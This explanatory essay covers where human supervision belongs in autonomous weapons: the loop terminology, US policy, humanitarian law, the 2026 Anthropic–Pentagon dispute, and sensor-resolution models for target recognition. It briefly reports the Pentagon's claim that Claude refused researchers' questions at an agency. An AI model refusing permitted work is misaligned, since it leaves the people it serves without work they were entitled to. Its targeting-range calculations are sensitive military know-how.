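# Where Human Supervision Belongs in Autonomous Systems: Technical Limits and Ethical Limits

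## Human in, on and out of the loop

In human supervision of an autonomous system, a machine carries out a task by itself while a person approves its actions, watches them or can stop them. Designers of cars, aircraft, hospital equipment and weapons all have to decide where to put that person. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People supervise autonomous systems for two reasons. The machine may not sense or judge well enough, which is a technical limit, or the decision may be one that people ought not to hand over even to a machine that never erred, which is a normative limit. The usual terms for the person's position are in, on and out of "the loop", the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting.

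### One attack, step by step

A hypothetical attack shows where a person could supervise an autonomous weapon. After a scout reports a tank near a farm, a unit launches a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it.

The drone first searches for a target. A pilot may steer it by hand, or someone may set the search area in advance by drawing a box on a map and leave the flying to software. Detection comes next and means only that the camera shows something, such as a warm patch beside a barn. Recognition then assigns the patch to a category, such as tank, tractor or bus. An operator can judge the image unaided or read a label that software has put on it.

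Choosing the target is a separate step from recognising it. The vehicle may be a tank and still be the wrong target, because it burnt out last week or because the unit's own side has captured it. A person or a program has to decide whether to attack it. The next step is approval, if the design requires it. The operator may have to press a key before the drone can attack, the drone may signal the coming attack and go ahead after ten seconds unless the operator objects, or it may dive without pausing. Release is the moment when the weapon is committed to the attack, here the start of the dive. An operator may still have a few seconds to abort if the radio works.

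Real drones differ mostly in these later steps. Human operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, and gave up control only at the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final target groups on screen, but each drone could correct its flight path after losing the radio signal and use onboard software to identify and rank targets. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that appeared in February 2025, as autonomous, and the drone can reportedly go from search to impact without an operator. That description comes from Russia's opponent in the war, so it deserves some caution.

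### The three positions

The three terms, in the form the weapons debate took up, come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the organisation wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The words themselves are older; the US Air Force had already predicted that humans would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Widened slightly, so that they cover machines other than weapons, the definitions are these:

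- Human in the loop: the system cannot carry out the action until a human approves it.
- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it.
- Human out of the loop: the system acts with no human able to approve or stop the individual action.

The difference between having a human in the loop and on the loop is what happens when the human does nothing. If the operator hesitates or looks away, a system with a human in the loop does not attack, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. A supervised drone has a human on the loop only while its communications link holds. If jamming cuts the link and the drone's software carries on, the human is out of the loop for the rest of that flight.

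Humans are "out of the loop" when a drone attacks a tank without a person deciding to attack that particular tank, even though a person launched the drone and marked its operating area on a map.

A person can also hold one of these positions in name only. *Losing Humanity* discusses the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to a US Army publication, a human operator certifies each target, which would put the operator in the loop. Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, described the operator as having only a veto and half a second to use it, which would put the operator on the loop at best. Human Rights Watch therefore also calls supervised weapons "fully autonomous" when the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. This is sensible, but it makes the classification depend on how much supervision is enough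 as well as on the system's design, and the three definitions don't specify how much that is.

### The American categories

The United States sorts the same weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines its categories without the word "loop". It uses "engagement" to mean one attack by a weapon on one target.

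A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator chooses what to engage. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

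The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs these categories with the loop terms: semi-autonomous with "in", supervised with "on", and autonomous with "out of". The match is imperfect because the American term "autonomous" also covers supervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out in a review of the directive's first edition. A weapon that an American official calls autonomous may therefore be one that a person can still stop.

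The wording is also awkward because it defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do but a semi-autonomous one by what its users *intend*. Anduril's Altius drones fall between the two. The company has marketed them with an "operator on the loop", and they can reportedly run a whole mission alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each potential target, which puts a human in the loop. Just Security concludes that the choice to let a weapon act alone matters as much as its ability to do so. That seems right, and it means that an army could change the weapon's category by changing an order, without modifying the weapon. However, the evidence on the Altius comes largely from the firm that sells it.

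The semi-autonomous category depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group." The Department of Defense gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks and excludes general classes such as "any tank of this model." In a hard case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the operator selected those targets. The operator chose the group, but the software has to work out which tanks were in it, and the definition provides no way to tell when the operator's choice has lapsed.

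All this wording dates from January 2023. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) noted that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had directed the department to update it within 90 days.

### Which loop?

Even with exact definitions, "the loop" is ambiguous unless it is clear which actions it includes. An opinion piece in the magazine Providence illustrates this with the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot detects an aircraft on the fighter's radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft again and calculates how to intercept it. The human is out of the loop if the loop includes only the choice of a course to the target, but in the loop if it also includes the decision to attack that aircraft.

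The US Department of Defense counts missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that only the selected targets will be within the seeker's reach when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on what the crew does and what else is flying nearby, as well as on the missile. If another aircraft strayed within the seeker's reach during the flight, the missile might home in on it, and the pilot's choice would no longer determine what the missile hits.

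Public statements about policy contain the same ambiguity. Human Rights Watch (2013) read the original directive as requiring, for the time being, a human "in-the-loop" for lethal force. In June 2026 NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The *Providence* article denies that this is or ever was the policy, except for nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service also finds no prohibition on developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Both are right about the text of the directive, which demands "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not necessarily approval of each attack. The official statement can be true only if "in the loop" includes the officer who ordered the launch. In that sense, every weapon ever deployed has had a human in the loop, so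 the phrase no longer rules anything out.

Other sources use the terms differently. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story from June 2026, quotes revised American targeting doctrine in which a "human in the loop" system is one where a human *initiates* the action. A system that starts an attack sequence by itself and then waits for permission has a human in the loop under the definition above, but not under the doctrine's. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) places Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, out of the loop, on the ground that a human can hardly keep up with it. According to Human Rights Watch, an Iron Dome operator has to give the command to fire, so the human is in the loop, however rushed.

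For weapons, the most useful convention is to draw the loop around the single engagement, since that is where a person or machine selects who or what gets hit. Campaigners and many diplomats have looked for a better phrase, above all "meaningful human control", the demand that humans have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for what it does. The writer in Providence argues instead that we should define the human's task first and then ask where a machine could help, whereas talk of the loop starts from the machine's task and fits the human in afterwards.

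### Levels of automation

Automation researchers had a finer scale long before the argument about weapons. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published it in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The table paraphrases the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, and its right-hand column adds the nearest loop term.

| Level | What the computer does | Human's position |
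|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts | Does everything |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Out of the loop for that action |
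| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | Out of the loop |

Between levels 5 and 6, the effect of the operator's silence changes from "no attack" to "attack". The scale also separates cases that the loop terms group together. At level 2, the operator watching the farm sees every vehicle in view and chooses among them. At level 5, the operator sees one box around one vehicle and a request for permission. Both operators are in the loop, but the one at level 5 may never learn that a second tank stood farther from the house.

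A single number is still too coarse, because a machine can do one part of a job alone and leave another part entirely to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, therefore split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can set each one anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. They proposed that the designer judge a setting first by its effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the machine's reliability and how serious a wrong outcome would be.

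The SGR-1, a sentry gun that South Korea installed for testing along its border with the North in 2010, shows how much the level of automation can vary between functions in one system. According to Human Rights Watch, its heat and motion sensors detect people and alert a command post, so gathering is close to fully automatic, as is at least the simplest part of the analysis. Soldiers then speak to the person through the machine and decide whether to shoot, which puts deciding near the bottom of the scale. The gun fires on their command. An engineering journal reported that the sentry also has an automatic mode, which would move deciding to the top of the scale without any change to the sensors or the gun. The US Navy describes the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, as searching, detecting, evaluating, tracking and engaging autonomously, so it can perform all four functions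 unaided.

The four functions also mostly clarify the case of the air-to-air missile, in which the pilot decides and the missile acts. But the missile has to gather and analyse its own information to act, and a mistake there can undo the pilot's decision. Analysis and decision also overlap in the farm example, where software that labels the warm patch "tank" and leaves everything else off the screen partly chooses the target.

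### What the law asks of the attack

The unit at the farm must also obey international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of the duties it imposes apply directly to the steps of an attack.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, so the unit may strike the tank but not the farmer's tractor. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so the unit may have to spare the tank when a dozen people are sheltering in the barn beside it. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take feasible care before and during an attack, such as waiting for a bus to pass or aborting the dive if the bus stops next to the tank.

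These duties apply to different functions. Distinction depends heavily on gathering and analysing information, such as whether a target is a tank or a tractor. Proportionality belongs mainly to deciding, because a camera cannot measure the military value of destroying a particular tank at a particular time. Precautions apply to all four functions and include aborting an attack, which requires a person or a program to keep watching after the weapon is released. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that machines could not meet such standards, because telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding human intentions. The US government was more hopeful in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, which said that automated identification, tracking and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. The two positions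 conflict less than they seem to, since a machine might guide a warhead more precisely than any pilot and still be unable to tell whether a man beside the tank is surrendering.

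## Two kinds of reason for keeping a human

A drone that cannot tell whether the man beside a tank is surrendering needs a human supervisor because of a technical limit, which better cameras and software might one day remove. Someone who thinks no machine should decide to kill the man, surrendering or not, has an ethical reason for keeping a human supervisor, and better software would not change it.

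The perfect-machine test distinguishes technical limits from normative ones. A reason for human supervision is a technical limit if it would not apply to a machine that never misreads what its sensors show and never malfunctions. If the reason would still apply, it is a normative limit, whether it comes from ethics, law or policy.

The test applies to people's reasons. An army officer may want a human operator to supervise a drone because its software confuses tractors with tanks, while a campaigner who believes killing should be a human decision may want the same operator for that reason. They agree about today's drones but will disagree once the software improves.

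Engineers give both kinds of reason too. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, in industries from banking to defence, about how they come to trust AI. A consultant on underwater robots gave a technical reason. He wanted a human in the loop at the start, and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. He described how engineers once gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests, after which it strayed off course and triggered its kill switch. A software architect in defence surveillance said that his country's law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions, and that this law, rather than the technology, rules out having a human merely on the loop.

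That is one architect's account of the law in an unnamed country, so it is weak evidence of what national laws generally require. A rule about responsibility also may not require a human to approve each attack, since an officer can be responsible for a weapon that they only watch. The architect added that the legal framework would change rapidly in an active conflict. If he is right, a normative limit may not last long. Better machines won't remove it, but a parliament can by changing the law. A change in the law can't remove a technical limit, such as a camera's inability to see through fog.

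### Able and permitted

Whether a machine can do a task and whether people would let it do the task alone are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | People would let it act alone | People would not let it act alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is able** | Missile interception | A reliable sentry gun that fires at people |
| **The machine is unable** | A driverless car in fog | An anti-personnel weapon in a city |

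The right-hand column reflects the view that machines should be banned from targeting people. American policy contains no such ban, so some officials might put both of those examples in the left-hand column.

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has defended autonomy in missile interception with a hypothetical case, reported by SecurityWeek, in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and a human operator may not be able to make out the target by eye. Michael considered an autonomous response low-risk because it would happen in space, against an incoming object. He also asked who could oppose a laser that shot down drones by itself to protect a base full of sleeping soldiers. Both examples suit his argument because the targets are objects and there are few bystanders. The same interceptor near a busy airport would have to tell missiles from airliners,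 and it might no longer count as capable of the job.

Few people believe that steering a car should be reserved for humans on principle. If fog hides a pedestrian from the car's sensors, the car needs a human driver or has to stop, but it no longer needs the human once it can sense the pedestrian reliably.

No existing sentry gun never mistakes a farmer for an infiltrator and always notices when someone surrenders. If a successor to South Korea's border gun met that standard, there would be no technical reason to have a soldier decide whether to fire. Anyone who still wanted a soldier to decide would have a normative reason.

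A weapon that hunts fighters in a city faces both obstacles. The fighters may wear no uniform, and many people would object to the weapon even if it could identify them. If engineers solved the recognition problem, the weapon would still lack permission, like the sentry gun. Human Rights Watch's 2012 claim that machines cannot read human intentions is a technical objection, so a critic who relied on it alone would have to drop it if machines learned to read them.

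### Two prohibitions in one proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, recommended in an August working paper that a future treaty prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". States discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). After talks there ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, the ICRC urged states in November to also prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, Anews reported.

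The ban on unpredictable weapons rests mostly on a technical limit. If engineers could show how a weapon would behave wherever an army used it, the ban would no longer cover that weapon. But even a drone that never mistook a tractor for a tank could surprise its user, because which tank it hits, and when, depends on what drives into the search area. A smaller search area and a shorter flight would make the drone's strikes more predictable, but better software would help little.

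The ban on targeting people has no exception for accurate weapons, so the imaginary sentry gun would break it even if it never shot the wrong person. The ban would therefore work as a normative limit, although people may support it for different reasons. Some hold that killing by machine violates human dignity. Others have a technical worry that a machine may not detect when a person stops being a lawful target, which can happen in a second if they raise their hands.

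The word "directly" limits the ban to weapons that target people. A drone that destroys a tank may kill everyone inside, but its target is the tank, so the ban would not apply. This distinction makes more sense if part of the concern is recognition, and not only that machines would be killing people. Software can identify a tank by its shape, and the tank remains a military object whoever is driving it.

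The same mixture appears in the ICRC's proposal to restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, but a farmhouse is a military objective only while it is being used for military purposes, such as when snipers are firing from it. The restriction would apply even to a perfect machine, but the most obvious argument for it is that a camera shows what a building looks like more easily than what people are using it for. Because a rule without exceptions can still rest on a technical reason, the perfect-machine test has to cover the reasons for a rule as well as its wording.

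### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, got into a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The department's AI strategy, issued on 9 January, gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into its contracts for AI services (Department of War, 2026). Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

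On weapons, Anthropic's main reason was reliability, which is a technical limit by the perfect-machine test. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He thought such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said the department had not accepted an offer to work together on making the systems more reliable. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the next day, gave the same reason.

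Anthropic objected to mass surveillance for a different reason, calling it a violation of fundamental rights. Better AI would make this problem worse. Amodei warned that powerful AI could assemble scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

Amodei had a second concern about weapons. He wrote that they needed guardrails that do not exist today, and in remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast he raised, separately from reliability, an "oversight question" about a large army of drones with no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot. More accurate drones would not resolve this concern and would arguably make it more pressing, since soldiers can refuse an order. But Amodei left this normative question open, asking for a conversation about how to oversee such an army rather than a ban on it, and the refusal rested mainly on reliability.

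The Pentagon objected to a company having the authority to set the limit. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to AP's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. But he also wrote, in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*, that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". In a March statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said the dispute was about "one fundamental principle", the military's ability to use technology for all lawful purposes, and accused the vendor of trying to insert itself into the chain of command. In these remarks, the Pentagon did not address whether Claude could run a weapon safely.

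Parnell's denial is also narrower than it seems. An officer launching a swarm of drones counts as "human involvement", even if the drones then choose every target. Anthropic's exception was for weapons that automate selecting and engaging targets, so the two sides may have had different weapons in mind.

Anthropic mostly argued about whether the model was good enough, while the Pentagon mostly argued about who should decide that. Amodei conceded that the department, "not private companies", makes military decisions, but the two sides still disagreed about whether a supplier may refuse to sell its product for a particular use. The Pentagon's claim to authority would hold even if the machine were perfect, but because it concerns which humans write the rule, it is not a reason for or against having a human supervise a weapon.

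The administration responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordering federal agencies to stop using its products. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company, calling the record behind these actions "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a different statute. The majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the exclusion, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). That fits the Pentagon's public account. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

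In court the government also made a reliability argument. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the department feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic feared that a model would endanger soldiers and civilians by acting, while the department feared that it would fail to act. An autonomous weapon can go wrong in both ways, and reducing one kind of error often increases the other.

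### How good is good enough?

A technical limit disappears once the machine performs well enough. One could object that "enough" is a value judgement, so every technical limit is really normative.

The objection has some merit. Bosch and Kazman's team interviewed a driver-assistance engineer who aims for no more than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. If a million such cars each drove for an hour a day, that target would still allow a failure about every 100 days. Engineers can measure whether a car meets the target, but they cannot establish by measurement that a failure every 100 days is acceptable and one every 50 days is not. The defence architect in the same study said that military customers "struggle to define" how much error they would accept, even when they agree that some is unavoidable.

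A simple calculation shows where the value judgement enters. Suppose that a wrongful killing counts 20 times as heavily as a missed target, and let *p* be the probability that the person in the drone's camera is an enemy fighter. If the drone attacks, the expected cost is 20 × (1 − *p*), since the person is a civilian with probability 1 − *p*. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *p*, since it may have let a fighter go. Attacking is the better choice only if

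20 × (1 − *p*) < *p*, which means *p* > 20/21, or about 95%.

Of 21 people exactly at that threshold, on average 20 would be fighters and one would be a civilian. Sparing all of them would mean 20 missed targets, which by assumption is as bad as one wrongful killing. More generally, if a wrongful killing counts *k* times as heavily as a missed target, the threshold is *k*/(*k* + 1).

| Weight of a wrongful killing against a missed target | Attack only if *p* exceeds |
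|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 83.3% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

A drone that is 97% sure should attack if the weight is 20 and hold fire if it is 100. Nothing about the camera or the software settles which weight is right. (The calculation also assumes that a drone reporting 97% is right 97 times out of 100, which testers would have to establish.)

The weight also depends on the situation. In Michael's missile example, letting the missile through might be 1,000 times worse than wasting an interceptor on debris. The threshold then falls to 1/1,001, so the system should fire at anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a missile. The example seems easy because the harms are so unequal, but a single airliner in the area would change the answer. The Department of War made a similar judgement about military AI as a whole in its January strategy, which states that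 the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

So people have to make a value judgement to fix the standard. The distinction survives, though, because a machine that was always certain and always right would pass at any weight in the table. A normative limit behaves differently. Suppose that it is bad for a machine to kill anyone, even a lawful target, and call this extra cost *w*, measured in missed targets. With a weight of 20, the machine should attack only if

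20 × (1 − *p*) + *w* < *p*, which means *p* > (20 + *w*)/21.

If *w* is one half, the threshold rises from 95.2% to 97.6%. A soldier who was 96% sure could then fire when a machine with the same confidence should not. If *w* is 1 or more, the threshold reaches 100%, and no degree of accuracy is enough. A mild objection to killing by machine therefore has the same effect as a stricter accuracy standard, and the two can't be told apart from the threshold alone. They differ only as *p* approaches 1. People who think killing by machine is absolutely wrong would refuse to put a number on *w*, but they would reach the same verdict as someone who set it very high.

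### Weighing lives

The threshold calculation deals with doubt about who the target is. Proportionality, which sets expected civilian harm against military advantage, is harder to assign to one kind of reason. People who say that a machine can't make this judgement may mean that the machine is incapable of weighing lives, or that the law requires a human to make the judgement however capable the machine is.

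In the case of the tank beside the barn, a commander has to estimate how many civilians the explosion would kill and what destroying the tank is worth, then compare the two. Estimating the deaths is a technical task, which software may come to do better than people. The value of destroying the tank depends on the commander's plan, and is higher if infantry have to cross that field within the hour. The software can't get the plan from the drone's camera, but the commander could provide it.

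The comparison causes trouble for the perfect-machine test, because we can say that a machine never errs only if we can recognise an error. A label for a photograph of a tank can be checked against the correct one, but there is no such check for whether a dozen civilian deaths would be excessive in a particular attack on that tank, and experienced commanders may disagree. Lawyers commonly ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. Engineers could test a machine against the decisions of many commanders, but a high score would show that the machine predicts how people weigh lives, and some would deny that this amounts to weighing them.

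Even if the machine's answers always matched those of a reasonable commander, the legal duty would still fall on the people who plan and order attacks, because a drone can't owe a duty or be tried in court. This reason passes the perfect-machine test, so it is a normative limit. It requires a person to judge proportionality, but not necessarily in the last seconds before impact. An officer could decide that destroying any enemy tank in a stretch of empty farmland would be proportionate for the next ten minutes, and order the drone to hold fire if it detects a person on foot nearby. The officer would then have judged the attack's proportionality without being in the loop for the attack itself.

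For now, I think the machine's incapacity is the bigger obstacle for any weapon that would have to make the comparison itself.

The officer's advance judgement applies only while the facts stay close to what the officer foresaw. If the drone circles for an hour and a family takes shelter in the barn, nobody has judged the attack it is about to make. So even if a drone never mistakes a tractor for a tank, the need for human judgement limits how long, and over how wide an area, an army can let it operate unsupervised.

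## What the sensor can resolve

A drone can tell a tractor from a tank only if its camera records enough detail to distinguish them. Resolution is the finest detail a sensor can separate at a given distance and in given conditions. It is a technical limit on human operators as well as on software, since both depend on what the sensor recorded.

### Pixels on target

Each pixel in a digital camera records a single value for everything inside a narrow cone in front of the lens. The cone widens with distance, so a target fills fewer pixels the farther away it is. Engineers use the number of pixels across the target, or "pixels on target", as a first measure of what a camera can show.

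Suppose that a drone carries a thermal camera, which forms its picture from the heat that objects give off. The lens has a focal length of 50 mm and the pixels are 12 micrometres wide. At a distance of 1 km, one pixel covers

distance × pixel width ÷ focal length = 1,000 m × 0.000012 m ÷ 0.05 m = 0.24 m.

A target 0.75 m across, roughly the size of a crouching person, spans about three pixels. A tank 2.3 m high spans nearly ten.

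A longer lens puts more pixels on the target but shows less of the ground around it. If the picture is 640 pixels wide, the 50 mm lens covers about 154 m at 1 km and a 100 mm lens only 77 m, so an operator who sees the tank better may no longer see the bus approaching it. Smaller pixels would help little, because light spreads as it passes through a lens. At the wavelengths a thermal camera uses (around 10 micrometres), even a flawless lens 50 mm across blurs a point into a spot about as wide as one of these pixels. Finer detail requires a wider lens, which is heavier and more expensive, and both weight and price matter for a small drone that is used only once.

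### How much detail a person needs

In the late 1950s John Johnson, a US Army scientist working on night vision, measured how much detail people need to make out a target. His observers viewed military targets, mostly vehicles. *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited* (Leachtenauer, 2003) mentions the M-48 tank as one of them. Johnson matched each target to a pattern of dark and light bars at the same range. When observers could just perform a task, the finest bars they could make out showed how much detail the task required. He counted this detail in line pairs across the target. A line pair is one dark bar and one light bar, and a digital camera needs at least two pixels to show it.

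Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, a review for Sandia National Laboratories, list the results with their spread. The last two columns apply them to the 0.75 m target and the thermal camera above, using

range = target size × focal length ÷ (2 × line pairs × pixel width).

| Task | Line pairs for 50% success | Range | Range allowing for the spread |
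|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: something of military interest is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 1,560 m | 1,250–2,080 m |
| Orientation: which way it faces | 1.4 ± 0.35 | 1,120 m | 890–1,490 m |
| Recognition: its class, such as jeep or tank | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 390 m | 330–490 m |
| Identification: which member of the class | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 240 m | 200–320 m |

The commonly quoted figures of 1, 4 and 6.4 line pairs are right, but people who quote them often leave out the spread around each figure and the 50% success rate it represents. At 390 m, a group of observers would fail to recognise the target half the time. Sjaardema and her co-authors complain that designers remember a rule of four pixels on target for detection but forget its conditions.

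In 1974 Johnson and a colleague published an equation that extends the criteria to other success rates. Let *r* be the number of line pairs across the target divided by the number needed for 50% success. The probability of success is then

*P* = *r*^*E* ÷ (1 + *r*^*E*), where *E* = 2.7 + 0.7*r*.

With Johnson's original constants, the same camera and target give these results:

| Distance | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
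|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |
| 200 m | over 99% | 94% | 67% |
| 400 m | over 99% | 48% | 18% |
| 800 m | 94% | 10% | 3% |
| 1,600 m | 48% | 2% | under 1% |

At 800 m, an operator would almost always notice that something was there but would rarely know what it was. To raise the chance of recognition from 50% to 95%, the drone would have to halve its distance from about 380 m to about 190 m. A 99% chance would require about 145 m.

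These are success rates across many observers, not the probability *p* that a particular person on the screen is an enemy fighter, which also depends on how many fighters and civilians are in the area. The rates also assume unlimited time to search. A 1978 extension of the model put the average time to find a target at 6.8 seconds when the picture had just enough detail for 50% success. An observer with only ten seconds would find the target in that picture about 38% of the time.

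### Better models, still built around the eye

Johnson knew that his numbers would change with the viewing angle and with how well the equipment preserved contrast. He meant them for his own branch of the Army, but they spread because designers needed such numbers.

The Army's 1990 ACQUIRE model based the target's size on two dimensions instead of one and lowered the requirements to 0.75 line pairs for detection, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification. If the 0.75 m target in the example is as tall as it is wide, these values increase the same camera's detection range to about 2,080 m and its recognition range to 520 m.

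A deeper problem was that Johnson's method uses only the finest bars visible at the target's contrast. Two cameras might have the same limit, while one shows everything coarser than that limit crisply and the other shows it as a grey smear. The criteria would rate them equally. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, called this insensitivity a fundamental flaw and proposed the targeting task performance (TTP) metric, which adds up usable contrast over every level of detail:

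*V* = (target size ÷ distance) × ∫ √(*C* ÷ *T*(*ξ*)) d*ξ*.

Here *C* is the target's contrast with its background, *ξ* is the fineness of the detail, and *T*(*ξ*) is the lowest contrast at which an observer using that camera can see detail that fine. The integral covers all detail for which *C* exceeds *T*. A camera that blurs coarse detail has a higher *T* for that detail and so a lower *V*.

The TTP metric is an improvement, but it is less convenient to use. Sjaardema and colleagues explain that it has no standard value for 50% success, so experimenters have to measure one for each combination of camera, scene and target. *TOD to TTP calibration* (Bijl, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) reports that TTP was by then the US Army's standard model but had no matching laboratory or field test of a real camera. The paper compares it with a Dutch method that does have such a test, in which observers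 report which way a small triangle points.

None of these constants carries over directly to machine vision. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) describes the Army's model as predicting how a group of human observers performs with an infrared camera, and the TTP metric includes the eye's sensitivity to contrast in *T*. Software can use differences between pixels that are too faint for a person to notice, but it may also fail on a picture that any soldier could interpret.

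The closest comparison is *MRTD* (2018), in which people and software judged how many four-bar patterns they could make out in the same thermal images. *MRTD* reports very similar results for the two, but only after the researchers had tuned the software to match by adjusting the signal strength it required. That is encouraging for measuring cameras by machine, though counting bars is much easier than recognising a half-hidden truck. *YOLOatr* (2025) claims that its software reliably recognises targets in thermal images that are "prohibitive" for human vision, but this claim comes from the software's own developers. If it holds up, Johnson's 390 m could be an underestimate for a machine, though software's classification errors are a separate matter from resolution.

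Neither a person nor software can observe detail that the sensor didn't record. Software can combine several frames of a moving scene into a sharper image, because each frame samples the target at slightly different points. It can also add plausible detail to a single frame, based on the images it was trained on. A rifle added this way is a guess about what people in such images usually carry, and an operator might easily mistake it for evidence.

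### What shortens the range

The example so far assumes clear air, a steady camera and a target that stands out from its background. War seldom supplies all three.

Haze, fog and smoke absorb and scatter a fixed fraction of the light over each stretch of distance, so the losses multiply. Fog that passes 10% of the light over one kilometre passes 1% over two. In a simplified calculation that Sjaardema and colleagues reproduce, the chance of detecting a target at 10 km falls from 85% in perfectly clear air to 54% when a quarter of the light gets through, and to 32% when a tenth does. Fog usually hinders ordinary cameras more than infrared ones. Drifting smoke obstructs the view less than steady smoke of the same average density because it thins from time to time. A drone that can wait may therefore get a clear view.

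**Darkness and heat.** A thermal camera works at night, but it loses paint, markings and other details that don't differ in temperature. In a 2003 test with 12 different tanks, observers needed 7.5 line pairs for 50% success in visible light and 11.5 in infrared. The second figure would cut the identification range in the example from 240 m to about 136 m. A target also fades as its temperature approaches that of its surroundings. For moderately cluttered scenes, a formula from 2004 puts the line pairs needed for detection at

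6 ÷ Δ*T*² + 0.75,

where Δ*T* is the target's thermal contrast in degrees. At a contrast of three degrees, the camera in the example would detect the target at about 1,100 m. At one degree the distance falls to about 230 m, even though the number of pixels on target at any given distance is the same. A person in a warm field at dusk could fade in this way within an hour.

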